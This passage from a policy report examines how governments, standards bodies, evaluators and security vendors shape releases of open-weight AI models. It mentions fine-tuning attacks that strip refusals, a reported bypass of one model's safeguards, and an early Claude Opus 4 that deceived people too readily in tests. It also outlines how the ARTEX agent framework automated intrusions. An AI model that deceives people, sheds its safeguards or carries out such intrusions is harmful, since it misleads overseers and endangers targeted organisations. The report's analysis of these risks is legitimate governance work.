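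This may be because Moonshot and DeepSeek had little reason to hand unreleased models to an American intelligence agency, so a voluntary test for open models would have fallen mainly on American developers. CAISI can also test a Chinese model once it is public, as it did with GLM-5.2, but that is too late to influence the release.

The White House finalised its framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot check where the exemption begins. An American company that offered a hosted service before publishing the weights, as Moonshot did with K3, might be exempt, or might be expected to submit the model because it was closed at launch.

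The US government has also used compulsion when it was worried enough. It issued the June export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after Amazon reported a way around Fable's safeguards, according to Gold (2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). To get the order lifted, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on standards for future releases, according to Reuters (*US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*). OpenAI limited early access to GPT-5.6 at the government's request, but a developer may not see such a request as entirely voluntary after a competitor's best model was switched off for 18 days.

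Export controls are much harder to apply to a published model, because American export rules generally exclude technology that is already public. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences to export the weights of some closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but it exempted published weights. The Commerce Department formally rescinded the rule in November 2026, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A law requiring permission to publish would also face a free-speech challenge. In cases that began in the 1990s, American courts held that encryption source code can be protected speech, but whether model weights can be too is unsettled.

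The US government has more control over foreign developers' access to chips than over their releases. Since 19 November, it has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China, even if the data centre is elsewhere (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). This may matter a good deal, because the Chinese lab Moonshot trained K3 on servers in Thailand, according to the policy researcher Ryan Fedasiuk, who cites the White House in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*. But the rule may not survive in court. WilmerHale notes that the Commerce Department used to say that renting out computing power was not an export, and had backed a bill to give it the authority to regulate such rentals.

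Restricting chips is also a crude way to make releases safer. It slows a developer that tests carefully as much as one that does not, and has no effect on models that already exist. Trade blacklists have a similar weakness. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that by October the government had not put any open-weight developer on the Entity List, its main blacklist, over claims of distillation. Z.ai had been on the list since January 2025 for other reasons, and later published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

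### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, counting the developer's own later fine-tuning. They must publish a report on a new model's intended uses and restrictions by the time they release it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Developers normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state.

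SB 53 makes no exception for open weights, but its training-compute threshold is ten times as high as Europe's. ChinaTalk reports that, as of 20 October 2026, no released Chinese model was estimated to have reached it. The law would therefore apply to an American company that published a model from one of its largest training runs, but probably not to Moonshot for publishing K3.

New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law, and the final version relies on disclosure instead. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, a shorter deadline than California's normal one. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services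 will oversee developers.

Illinois's earlier AI laws deal with particular uses. Since August 2025 companies there may not offer AI as a therapist, and since January 2026 employers may not use it in ways that discriminate against workers. These rules apply equally to open and closed models because they bind the clinic or employer. In 2026 Illinois legislators considered SB 3444, which OpenAI supported. It would have protected developers from liability for mass deaths or enormous financial losses if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill would have let open-weight developers easily limit their liability by publishing reports, and it would have removed one of the few legal reasons to withhold a dangerous model.

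Federal officials may yet weaken the state laws. In a December 2025 executive order, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that his administration considered too burdensome. The order cannot repeal those laws, so Congress would have to override them or a court would have to strike them down.

### Liability for altered copies

California nearly enacted a much stricter law, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or comparable harm, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The attorney general could have sued developers who broke these rules.

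Much of the argument about the bill concerned derivative models. A developer would have remained responsible for copies that other people fine-tuned, unless the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ calculations and cost more than $10 million. That is more computing than the largest Chinese models are thought to have needed for their entire training, so the original developer would have remained responsible for almost all derivatives.

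Supporters of this rule had a fair point that developers know people will strip refusals from an open model, and only developers can take this into account before release. Opponents, including Meta and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, feared that the rule would end open releases of large models, because no company could control what strangers did with the weights. Legislators softened the bill by requiring reasonable care instead of a guarantee, and by limiting the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it anyway in September 2024. He objected mainly that it singled out expensive models, whether or not anyone used them for something risky, and ignored smaller ones that might be just as dangerous.

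EU rules make it easier for responsibility to pass to whoever modifies a model. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider if the modification takes more than a third as much computing as the original training. "Provider" is the Act's term for the company responsible for a model. Under the Code's transparency chapter, the new provider only has to document its own changes. If the original model posed systemic risk, the new provider also takes on the heavier duties that apply to such models.

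For a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, a third is about 6.7 × 10²⁴. Fine-tuning K3 on 300 million tokens, the amount used in the *Deep Ignorance* attack, would take about 1.9 × 10²⁰, or about 36,000 times less. Someone who fine-tunes K3 to help hackers would therefore not become a provider, while a company that spent months improving the model's Polish might. The Code partly makes up for this by calling for the original developer to use safeguards that withstand fine-tuning attacks, taking into account how it releases the model. But it would make more sense to put some duties directly on anyone who knowingly removes a safeguard and publishes the resulting model, however little computing that takes.

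People who are harmed may also be able to claim compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which would protect a hobbyist but perhaps not a company that publishes weights to attract paying customers. Someone who substantially modifies a product can become liable as its manufacturer. It is less clear whether a court would find the original model defective because its safeguards were easy to remove.

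### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of export-controlled technology. Companies could not export six of them at all and would need a licence for the other 17, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026). Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) says the technologies that would be banned include tools that write malicious code and disguise it automatically, if they meet certain technical thresholds and could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems.

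A company would also need a licence to export the weights of any model that took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's top ten. ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models with at least 2 trillion parameters, including K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, and none from DeepSeek or Z.ai. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, which would add to that count.

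The top-ten condition is broad. The ministries did not say whose ranking counts, and a model could qualify through its safety, its training efficiency or how often people use it. A cheap, popular model could count as "world-leading" without being especially capable. A developer could avoid the size condition by keeping its model just under 2 trillion parameters, but it would have little control over where other companies' models ranked.

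Whether a model needs an export licence may depend on how the company delivers it. Jincheng Tongda & Neal explain that a company could serve foreign customers from computers in China without exporting anything in the legal sense. Giving a foreign customer the weights would be an export, even if the company kept the intellectual property. Running the model on its own servers in Singapore would also be an export, but might get automatic approval. A lightweight version on a phone would fall outside these limits.

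The proposed controls would exempt technology that is already public, and could make licences for open-source technology automatic. A ministry spokesperson quoted in Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* said that companies could go ahead with such exports once they had registered them. But Akin describes the automatic route as available only for restricted technology. The first company to publish a banned hacking tool might therefore be making an illegal export, yet once the tool was public, everyone else could apparently share it freely.

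China's expanded export controls were still a proposal on 3 December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). The public had until 15 November to comment. One part has been in force since 16 October and requires companies to register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it to a foreign user or let a foreign company take control of it. Lawyers do not yet know whether this covers putting weights on a public website. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open releases.

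The draft is compatible with official support for open source, although there is some tension between the two. Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), a commentary in a state-run newspaper, defends controls on dangerous technology while promising that most AI will remain free to export. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, found that China's leaders tend to loosen control over technology when they feel behind and tighten it when they feel strong. The draft appeared three months after K3, which fits that pattern fairly well. Even with automatic licences, officials would know about each large release beforehand and could later end automatic approval.

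### Whether the draft explains developers' restraint

Chinese developers became more cautious at about the same time. Ding and Anderson describe the weaker hacking abilities of recent models as following the government's proposal, but the dates only partly support the idea that the proposal was the cause. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights in August, two months before the proposal. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro eight days after it, and could hardly have planned and carried out its data cuts in that time. Moonshot may have known what was coming, but there is no evidence that it did.

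The draft is more likely to have influenced Tencent, which released Hy4 on 4 November, and Alibaba, which launched Qwen4-Max without weights the day after the consultation closed. But Alibaba could have expected automatic approval for an open release, and it had good commercial reasons to keep its flagship closed. DeepSeek's December policy covers manipulation and loss of control, which are not among the draft's grounds for banning a model, so the draft cannot fully explain that policy either.

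Other pressures were building too. In October the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, Ding and Anderson report. In early November China's economic planning agency said it was speeding up new safety standards. The draft probably strengthened companies' existing caution and gave them a reason to talk about it in public. If the ministries finalise weak rules or drop the ban on attack tools, and developers then go back to publishing models with strong hacking skills, fear of regulation will look like a more important reason for that caution than it does now.

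In the short term, the draft may even have encouraged some releases. ChinaTalk points out that a company with a model above the thresholds has a reason to publish it before the rules are final, because public technology would be exempt.

### One model in three countries

Suppose a Chinese company publishes the weights of a model with 2.5 trillion parameters. An American cloud company hosts it, and a criminal in France rents access to the model and uses it to break into a French hospital's network.

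| Point in the chain | Who can act | What they can do | What they can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on rented chips in Thailand | US Commerce Department, Thai authorities | Restrict the supply of chips | Affect a finished model |
| Publication from China | Chinese Commerce Ministry | Under the draft, require registration or a licence | Recall copies |
| Availability in Europe | European Commission | Demand tests, fine the developer, order it to withdraw the model | Reach private copies |
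| Hosting in the United States | American courts and police | Obtain account records, seize servers | See copies that run elsewhere |
| The attack in France | French police and courts | Investigate, arrest and prosecute | Arrest someone abroad without help |

French police would start with the hospital's records, which might lead them to the American host. France and the United States both belong to the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, so the French could ask the United States to preserve the host's records quickly while they made a formal request for them. With luck, the account held with the host would lead to the criminal. The police would not need anything from the Chinese developer.

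If the criminal instead runs the model on private hardware in a fourth country, investigators lose their best source of evidence, the American host. If the fourth country refuses to cooperate, French police may identify the criminal but be unable to make an arrest. The Commission could fine the developer for poor testing, but this would not help the hospital, and collecting the fine could be difficult. A patient injured because the hospital's systems failed might sue under the Product Liability Directive. The hospital could not use the directive to recover its business losses, because it protects only individuals.

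China has the most control over this release, but most of the harm is in France. That gives Chinese officials less reason to be careful than the French would like. The same would be true of American officials if an American model were misused in China. Suppose a release brings the world benefits worth 100 and harms worth 200. If the developer's country gets 60 of the benefits and 40 of the harms, it gains 20 by allowing the release. The rest of the world gets 40 of the benefits and 160 of the harms, so it loses 120.

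### The case for an international agreement

An agreement between governments could make them take account of harm in other countries. It would also help with the problem that one developer's restraint achieves little if another publishes an equivalent model. Most of the strongest open models come from a few companies in China, the United States and Europe, so an agreement between those jurisdictions could cover nearly all the releases that matter for now.

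An international agreement not to publish models above a certain level of danger would be easier to monitor than many arms-control treaties. Inspectors cannot easily tell what a country is training in secret, but everyone can see when a company publishes weights, and any government with enough hardware can test them. A breach would therefore be hard to hide, although other countries could only punish it and could not undo it.

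At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Z.ai (then called Zhipu) joined OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in promising not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. This set a precedent, but each company chose its own thresholds and nobody could enforce the promise. Existing export-control agreements are not much use either. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate controls on military and dual-use technology, excludes information in the public domain, and China is not a member.

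Governments would first have to agree on what is too dangerous. The American benchmark for powerful hacking models is classified, so Chinese developers cannot use it to check their own models. Sharing it might reveal which attacks American agencies worry about or would like to carry out. Charles Li, an analyst at the security company TeamT5, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees hacking abilities as strategic assets. Neither government is likely to give up such abilities, but both could keep them and still agree not to let companies publish models that have them.

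Biology may be a better starting point for an agreement between countries, because a pandemic would also reach the country whose model had helped to cause it, and armies have less use for a weapon they can't aim. The agreement would still need a test that all sides accepted and a way to add countries as their developers caught up. A country outside the agreement could win a lot of users by releasing models that its members withheld.

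Advance notice would be a more modest goal. China's draft would have companies register some large open releases, and the American programme gives the government up to 30 days with closed models. If both governments applied a 30-day notice period to their most capable open models, and told each other when a test revealed a serious danger, software companies in every country would have a month to repair their systems. Neither government would have to ban anything, but the United States would have to reverse its August exemption, and China would have to give its rivals early warning about its companies' best models.

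## Standards bodies and independent evaluators

California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risks, but it does not prescribe a method. Lawmakers often leave such detail to standards. Committees of officials, companies and researchers write these standards, which are voluntary at first. Independent evaluators test the models. Neither group can usually stop a developer from publishing weights, so their influence depends on who relies on their work.

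### How a voluntary standard gains force

A standard has the most force when a law refers to it. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a company complies if it follows a harmonised standard, one that the European Commission requested and then listed in the EU's official journal. The company may use another method, but it must show that the method is good enough. SB 53 links standards to the law more weakly, because it requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks, which leaves them a lot of freedom.

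A buyer can have a similar effect through its contracts. If a health ministry buys AI systems only from certified developers, a developer must be certified to sell to it. Someone who downloads free weights doesn't negotiate with the developer, so this pressure falls mainly on developers that also sell hosting or support.

Auditors can certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI. They check that the company has procedures for identifying risks, assigning responsibility and correcting mistakes, but a company could follow all its procedures and still release a dangerous model.

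A standard can also become evidence in court. American courts sometimes judge negligence by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably prevent, which Judge Learned Hand expressed as a formula in 1947. If an extra test costs $1 million and would lower the chance of a $500 million disaster from 1% to 0.5%, it prevents $2.5 million of harm on average, so skipping it looks careless. If a published standard recommends the test, the developer can hardly claim that nobody knew about it. Following the standard helps the developer but may not be enough. In 1932 Hand held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios, although few tugs carried them. Claimants would also have to show that the release caused their loss, which is harder if someone else altered the model after release.

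Published comparisons of safety policies can put peer pressure on developers without legal enforcement. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 developers, none of them Chinese. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit, compared the EU Code of Practice with the policies of eight developers and listed no policy for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. A year later DeepSeek had a policy and Z.ai had co-written a framework. Such comparisons may have encouraged them, though the timing alone does not prove it. Developers can also copy text directly. METR (2025) offers a template for a company framework based on the EU Code, and an older version followed the Code's third draft, so a company could have adopted the wording before officials had finished the Code.

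### From draft to changed decision

The clearest example of a standards body influencing release decisions from start to finish concerns hosted chatbots in China. In October 2023 TC260, the country's committee for cybersecurity standards, published draft safety requirements for generative AI services, and it finalised them in February 2024. A company had to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and its model had to refuse at least 95% of those it should refuse. The document was only technical guidance, but it set out how to do the safety assessment that a company must pass before regulators register a chatbot for public use. A company whose model failed therefore had to change it or postpone the launch. A successor became a national standard in 2025. These requirements cover services for the Chinese public, so they do not stop a developer from posting weights on a foreign hub.

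DeepSeek is the best-documented case of outside influence on a developer's rules for releasing open weights. The red lines in its December policy draw on the framework that Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2026. The framework has no legal force, but it helped set the conditions under which DeepSeek may publish weights. Inc. Russia points out that the policy does not close any particular model, so any influence on DeepSeek's models would have to come later.

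Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 in August 2026. The framework it wrote with Concordia AI, which uses that release as an example of staged access, appeared in November, so it cannot have caused the delay, although earlier discussions might have. Tse and colleagues thank participants in workshops that Concordia co-hosted in Paris and Shanghai that year. Companies often turn their own practice into a standard. This is useful if the practice is good, but the company's compliance then shows little about whether the standard has changed anything.

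### What the standards bodies have published

| Body | Main texts | What they cover on open weights | Release decision or management process |
|---|---|---|---|
| TC260 (China) | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Risk disclosure, prohibited uses and security duties | Mostly process; no mandatory duties tied to capability |
| NIST (United States) | AI Risk Management Framework; draft guide on misuse | The draft guide covers models with published weights | The framework covers process; the draft guide also covers release |
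| CAISI (part of NIST) | Evaluations of individual models | Abilities and safeguards of Chinese open models | Evidence for a decision, but no release rule |
| CEN and CENELEC (Europe) | Standards for high-risk AI systems | Mainly products built on a model | Process and product requirements |
| ISO/IEC | 42001 on managing AI; 31010 on assessing risk | No specific release rule | Process |
| Frontier Model Forum (industry) | Briefs, including one on biological misuse | Safeguards that developers can choose from | A catalogue of measures |

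*《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice on the website of the state news agency Xinhua, confirms that TC260 released version 3.0 of the framework on 14 September 2026. The Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, guided the work. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* says that 26 institutes, universities and companies took part, and that the new version has five grades of risk and treats AI agents and robots as separate subjects. It also says the framework is meant to lead to national standards, then industry rules and finally company practice.

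*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) notes that version 2.0 of TC260's framework shows growing concern about the abuse of open models. Tse and colleagues report that TC260 wants developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, warn people who download a model about its risks, and specify prohibited uses. Their paper names version 2.0 in one passage but cites 3.0 as the source, so the wording may differ between versions. All these measures accompany a release and do not tell a developer when to withhold a model.

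In July 2026, an account run by Chinese state television cited a policy researcher who proposed letting developers fully open basic abilities and partly open some frontier ones, while putting high-risk abilities behind access controls and safety tests. HK01 republished the article as *全球下載量破百億 中國AI大模型開源力破西方偏見*. A media commentary is only a hint of policy, but this one is closer to a rule for releases than TC260's advice is.

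NIST's 2023 framework divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* describes it as a shared vocabulary, in contrast to the release gates that companies set for themselves. NIST's draft guide on misuse, published in 2024 and revised in January 2025, is more relevant to open weights. It advises developers to make sure they have managed the risk of misuse before they deploy a model, and notes that they can't easily take back published weights. This advice covers the release decision, but each developer still has to choose its own limit on risk.

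The European committees have offered less to open-weight developers. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but the committees missed the original deadline of April 2025. For general-purpose models, the Code of Practice serves in place of standards for now. The European standards may therefore be more useful to a clinic that builds a diagnostic product on Qwen than to Alibaba when it publishes Qwen.

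This leaves a gap where developers most need guidance. Özcan and colleagues find that governance lags particularly on whether, when and how to publish the weights of powerful models. Tse and colleagues say they were the first to set out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models, but they offer a method of judgement without numerical values.

### The UK institute's overview of measures

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (August 2025) groups the available measures into three types. Model-based measures change the weights, scaffolding-based measures are tools the developer publishes alongside them, and procedural measures concern how the developer tests, documents and releases the model.

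| Group | Measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based | Curating training data, tamper-resistant fine-tuning, marking or tracing weights | Filters make mistakes; people can undo tamper resistance or remove marks |
| Scaffolding-based | Filters and monitoring tools, watermarks on AI-generated content | Anyone with the weights can switch them off |
| Procedural | Full-access audits, documentation, staged release, customer checks, withdrawing or replacing a model, not publishing it | Most work only before the weights spread |

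Even the weakest group has some use. A filter that comes with the model protects deployers who want one and may stop users who do not know how to turn it off. Withdrawing a model does not remove existing copies, but it can slow their spread. The institute also suggests replacing a withdrawn model with a safer one, so that people abandon the old version sooner. That works only if the replacement is better at what they want, as Stability AI found.

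The institute's researchers rated each technique's effectiveness, robustness and need for further research. They call the ratings the "best guess" of the safeguards team's technical staff, so the ratings are informed opinion and can't be added up into a safety score. The techniques the team considers most important include curating the training data, which makes a release less dangerous, and full-access audits, which measure the remaining danger.

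The institute helped produce *Deep Ignorance*, so its staff were partly rating their own work when they favoured data curation. Anthropic's separate filtering experiment also supports data curation, though the effect was smaller. The case for full-access audits is stronger because it does not depend on one experiment. An auditor who can only send prompts cannot find out what a model will do after fine-tuning.

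The overview has influenced at least one later text, by Tse and colleagues, who cite it repeatedly, for example when they recommend moving customer checks to hubs and deployers. The overview also comes with an example checklist that developers can use to summarise how they manage the risks of a release. If a regulator or large buyer began to require the completed checklist, it would work much like a standard, even though it comes from a researchers' blog post.

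### What outside evaluators can change

An evaluator has the best chance of influencing a release if it receives the weights early and is allowed to fine-tune them. But the developer then decides who gets access and for how long, and may restrict what the evaluator can publish. Evaluators such as CAISI can test published weights without the developer's permission, but by then it is too late to stop the release.

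Some evaluators publish little even when they find problems. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai in 2025. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT rated nine of them as medium risk, but that most of the safety test results it has reported are anonymous. Without the names, buyers cannot tell which models to avoid. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* adds that a May 2025 update to CAICT's benchmark covered only hallucinations, in which a model states false information as fact, although the benchmark's topics also included whether a model seeks power.

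Evaluators' findings have led to changes in closed products. In September 2025 OpenAI said that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which could have let an attacker control the computers the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Apollo Research advised against deploying an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 because the model deceived people too readily in tests. Anthropic released a later version in May 2025, but Anthropic had also found problems with the early version on its own, so Apollo's advice may not have been decisive.

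Evidence that outside evaluators changed a release is scarcer for open models than for closed ones. Outsiders commented on OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss and had early access to Inkling and GLM-5.3, but the public accounts contain no example of their findings changing the weights or the release date. Private warnings may have had some unreported effect, since developers have little reason to publicize that an outsider had to stop them.

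Informal influence is even harder to trace. In Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, a researcher who trains AI agents at a Chinese lab says their team takes some of its safety cues from institutions such as METR. Those cues could well affect which tests the team runs, but the account is not evidence that METR has changed a release.

An evaluator's other work can also compromise its independence, as Concordia AI's ties to DeepSeek and Z.ai illustrate. In a small field, the people who understand the risks have often worked with the companies. A developer could reassure outsiders by letting a second evaluator repeat the most important tests. It could also publish the evaluators' dated recommendations and its response to each, so that outsiders could see whether the advice changed anything.

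### Slow standards, interested authors and empty promises

ISO typically takes about three years to develop a standard, while leading developers replace their models every few months. Testing against standards can add further delay. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, reviewed a proposal for governing frontier AI that relied on severe-risk evaluations, comparable reports, third-party audits and a procurement requirement, and objected that the necessary testing methods and certified assessors do not yet exist and would take years to build. In China, TC260's new framework is meant to combine company self-assessment, outside checks and spot checks by regulators. But in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), an official at the Cyberspace Administration's data centre says that the country still lacks routine professional tests for poisoned training data,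 backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safeguards.

A committee can reduce the delay by standardising the parts that change slowly. The advice to test a model after removing its refusals was good in 2025 and still is, but a list of dangerous test questions may be out of date within a year. The committee could put the questions in an annex and revise them separately. TC260 has published a new version of its whole framework every September since 2024, so standards bodies can move faster than ISO usually does, at least when the text is only guidance.

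Large companies have the expertise to write standards and an interest in what they contain. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, and all four make most of their money from closed products or services. In China, TC260's draft guide on the safe use of AI, *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), lists 22 contributing organisations. Six are technology companies, including Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Xiaomi. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are not listed. Contributors had an opportunity to influence the guide, but the list is not evidence that they used it against smaller rivals. Public bodies also outnumber the technology companies on the list.

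A standard can unintentionally burden small developers. An audit that costs $500,000 hardly matters to Alibaba, but it would use a tenth of a start-up's $5 million budget. The simpler evaluations that Tse and colleagues recommend for weaker models would limit this burden. Publicly funded evaluators could also test a small developer's model for free if it came close to a dangerous threshold. Exempting all small companies would be riskier, because a small team can fine-tune a powerful model that someone else trained.

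Developers may also adopt a standard's vocabulary without accepting any limit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most near zero on committing to look for previously unknown risks. Thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. A developer can comply with such a framework and still release almost any model. Standards bodies could make this harder by requiring a named test, a limit and a published result.

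### How many safety results developers publish

SemiAnalysis found that Chinese developers had published safety results for only 31 (3.6%) of the 857 models they released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Only nine models (1.1%) had results published by launch. The smaller number matters more for open weights, because results published later come too late for outsiders to question the release decision. For 813 models, SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all. The count reached many news sites in October 2026 through an article by Eduardo Baptista of Reuters, which also appeared in French as *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA ne publient les résultats des tests de sécurité*.

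SemiAnalysis counted only specific results for a named model, such as those on harmful answers, privacy or dangerous abilities, and excluded general statements that a company had tested its model. This helps explain why Chae and colleagues' keyword search found safety content on most of the model cards they checked.

The 3.6% is not a rate for open-weight models. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) reports that the sample contained 741 product models and 116 research models, and that SemiAnalysis recorded separately whether the weights were available. SemiAnalysis did not apply a flagship's result to other sizes and versions, so a company that tested its flagship and released ten smaller versions without separate results would score one out of 11, or 9%. SemiAnalysis warned against using the percentages to rank companies by safety, because companies name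 and divide their models differently.

Companies may also test without publishing the results. The South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* (2025) cites a person familiar with the matter who said DeepSeek had run internal tests for frontier risks. The count does not show that Chinese developers disclose less than American ones. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* notes that SemiAnalysis gave no comparable American figures, though leading American companies have published safety reports for some major models.

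SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests covering hacking, biology and loss of control. This is more telling than a lack of tests for weak models, which may not need them as frontier models do. Concordia's assessment of DeepSeek's V4-Pro-0813 came out in November, after the count ended.

For open weights, it would be more useful to count only capable models, and to record whether the developer published test results for the model without its safeguards before releasing the weights. American developers would not score very well either. OpenAI published such results for gpt-oss, but Thinking Machines gave only its conclusions for Inkling.

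## Security vendors, model hubs, cloud hosts and buyers

When a developer publishes no safety results, the companies that handle its model after release often have the next chance to find problems. They cannot forbid a release, but they can make the model harder to get, harder to misuse or less profitable.

| Actor | What it can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Security vendors | Test models, investigate attacks, scan files, sell filters | Most see a model only after release |
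| Model hubs | Gate, label or remove a model | Existing copies keep working |
| Cloud hosts | Decline to offer a model, filter it, watch customers | Cannot see copies that run elsewhere |
| Buyers | Refuse a model that lacks evidence | Care mostly about their own risks |

To judge whether security vendors, model hubs, cloud hosts or buyers influence developers, one can check whether a developer later changed its model, release date or terms, and whether there is evidence of why. A change that follows a warning may have another cause.

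### The attacks in 14 countries

On 29 October 2026 CrowdStrike, which sells software for detecting intrusions, published a report on a Chinese-linked espionage group it calls Vapor Panda. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026), the group began using an AI hacking framework called ARTEX on 17 October. Over 11 days the group attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries, telecoms companies and American defence firms.

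ARTEX is software that connects a language model to hacking tools. A person chooses the targets, a main agent divides the work among other agents, and the agents record their findings in a shared graph. When one route into a network fails, they try another. In one intrusion, the planning agents processed about 1.4 billion tokens. According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), a CrowdStrike executive said ARTEX could issue more than 1,500 commands an hour, compared with up to 40 for a person typing.

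CrowdStrike recovered transcripts in which the operator gave the agents instructions in Chinese. It confirmed that the group had been active inside nine organisations' systems and had installed a backdoor there. CrowdStrike also told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 targets were compromised, but that figure includes cases in which it had only moderate confidence, so nine is the safer minimum. The targets were in 14 countries, but the confirmed victims may have been in fewer.

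The agents mostly used DeepSeek, along with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify. Many of the techniques were familiar, so it is hard to tell how much DeepSeek added. In one attack on a Greek government body, the operator supplied authentication keys from a 2022 data export, and the agent used them to read mailboxes. Changing those keys would have blocked this means of access whichever model the group used.

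It is also unclear whether the group used DeepSeek's own service, another company's or a private copy. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that ARTEX can connect to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, or to any service that uses OpenAI's programming interface, as software for running models privately often does. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* refers to "commercially available LLMs" in its summary of CrowdStrike's findings, but this is the article's paraphrase and could mean either a paid service or models that anyone can get.

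If the group used DeepSeek's API, the company could have noticed the attacks and closed the account, and withholding the weights would have made no difference. If the group ran a private copy, DeepSeek could have acted only before releasing the weights. The finding therefore shows that hackers use a model whose weights are public, but not that they needed the weights.

TeamT5, a Taiwanese security company, had earlier obtained scripts and logs from several Chinese hacking groups. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reports that the groups liked DeepSeek for its low running costs and weak safeguards. The researchers had recorded no incidents involving the more powerful Kimi K3, which they thought was too expensive for hackers to run. Attackers also used closed models. One group used Anthropic's Claude Code inside a Taiwanese company's network, and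 a seller of hacking tools used ChatGPT to help decrypt stolen messages.

### Did the report change any policy?

China proposed its export controls on 16 October, the day before Vapor Panda started using ARTEX, so this campaign cannot have caused them. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, with its reduced hacking skills, five days before CrowdStrike published its report. Tencent's Hy4, Alibaba's hosted-only Qwen4-Max and DeepSeek's release policy all came after the report, so it could have influenced them.

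There is no direct evidence that it did. Ding and Anderson mention CrowdStrike's finding in their article on Chinese developers' restraint, but link that restraint to the proposed export ban. *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* attributes DeepSeek's policy to the growing autonomy of AI models and to warnings from China's standards committee. The attacks embarrassed DeepSeek and may have strengthened the case for caution inside the company, but that possibility does not meet the test.

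There is better evidence of a change in ARTEX itself. According to Google's security researchers, its developer withdrew the code in October because people were misusing it. Other security teams had also linked ARTEX to attacks by then, so CrowdStrike's report may not have been the reason. Copies and a commercial edition called ARTEX PRO are still circulating.

### Cisco's tests

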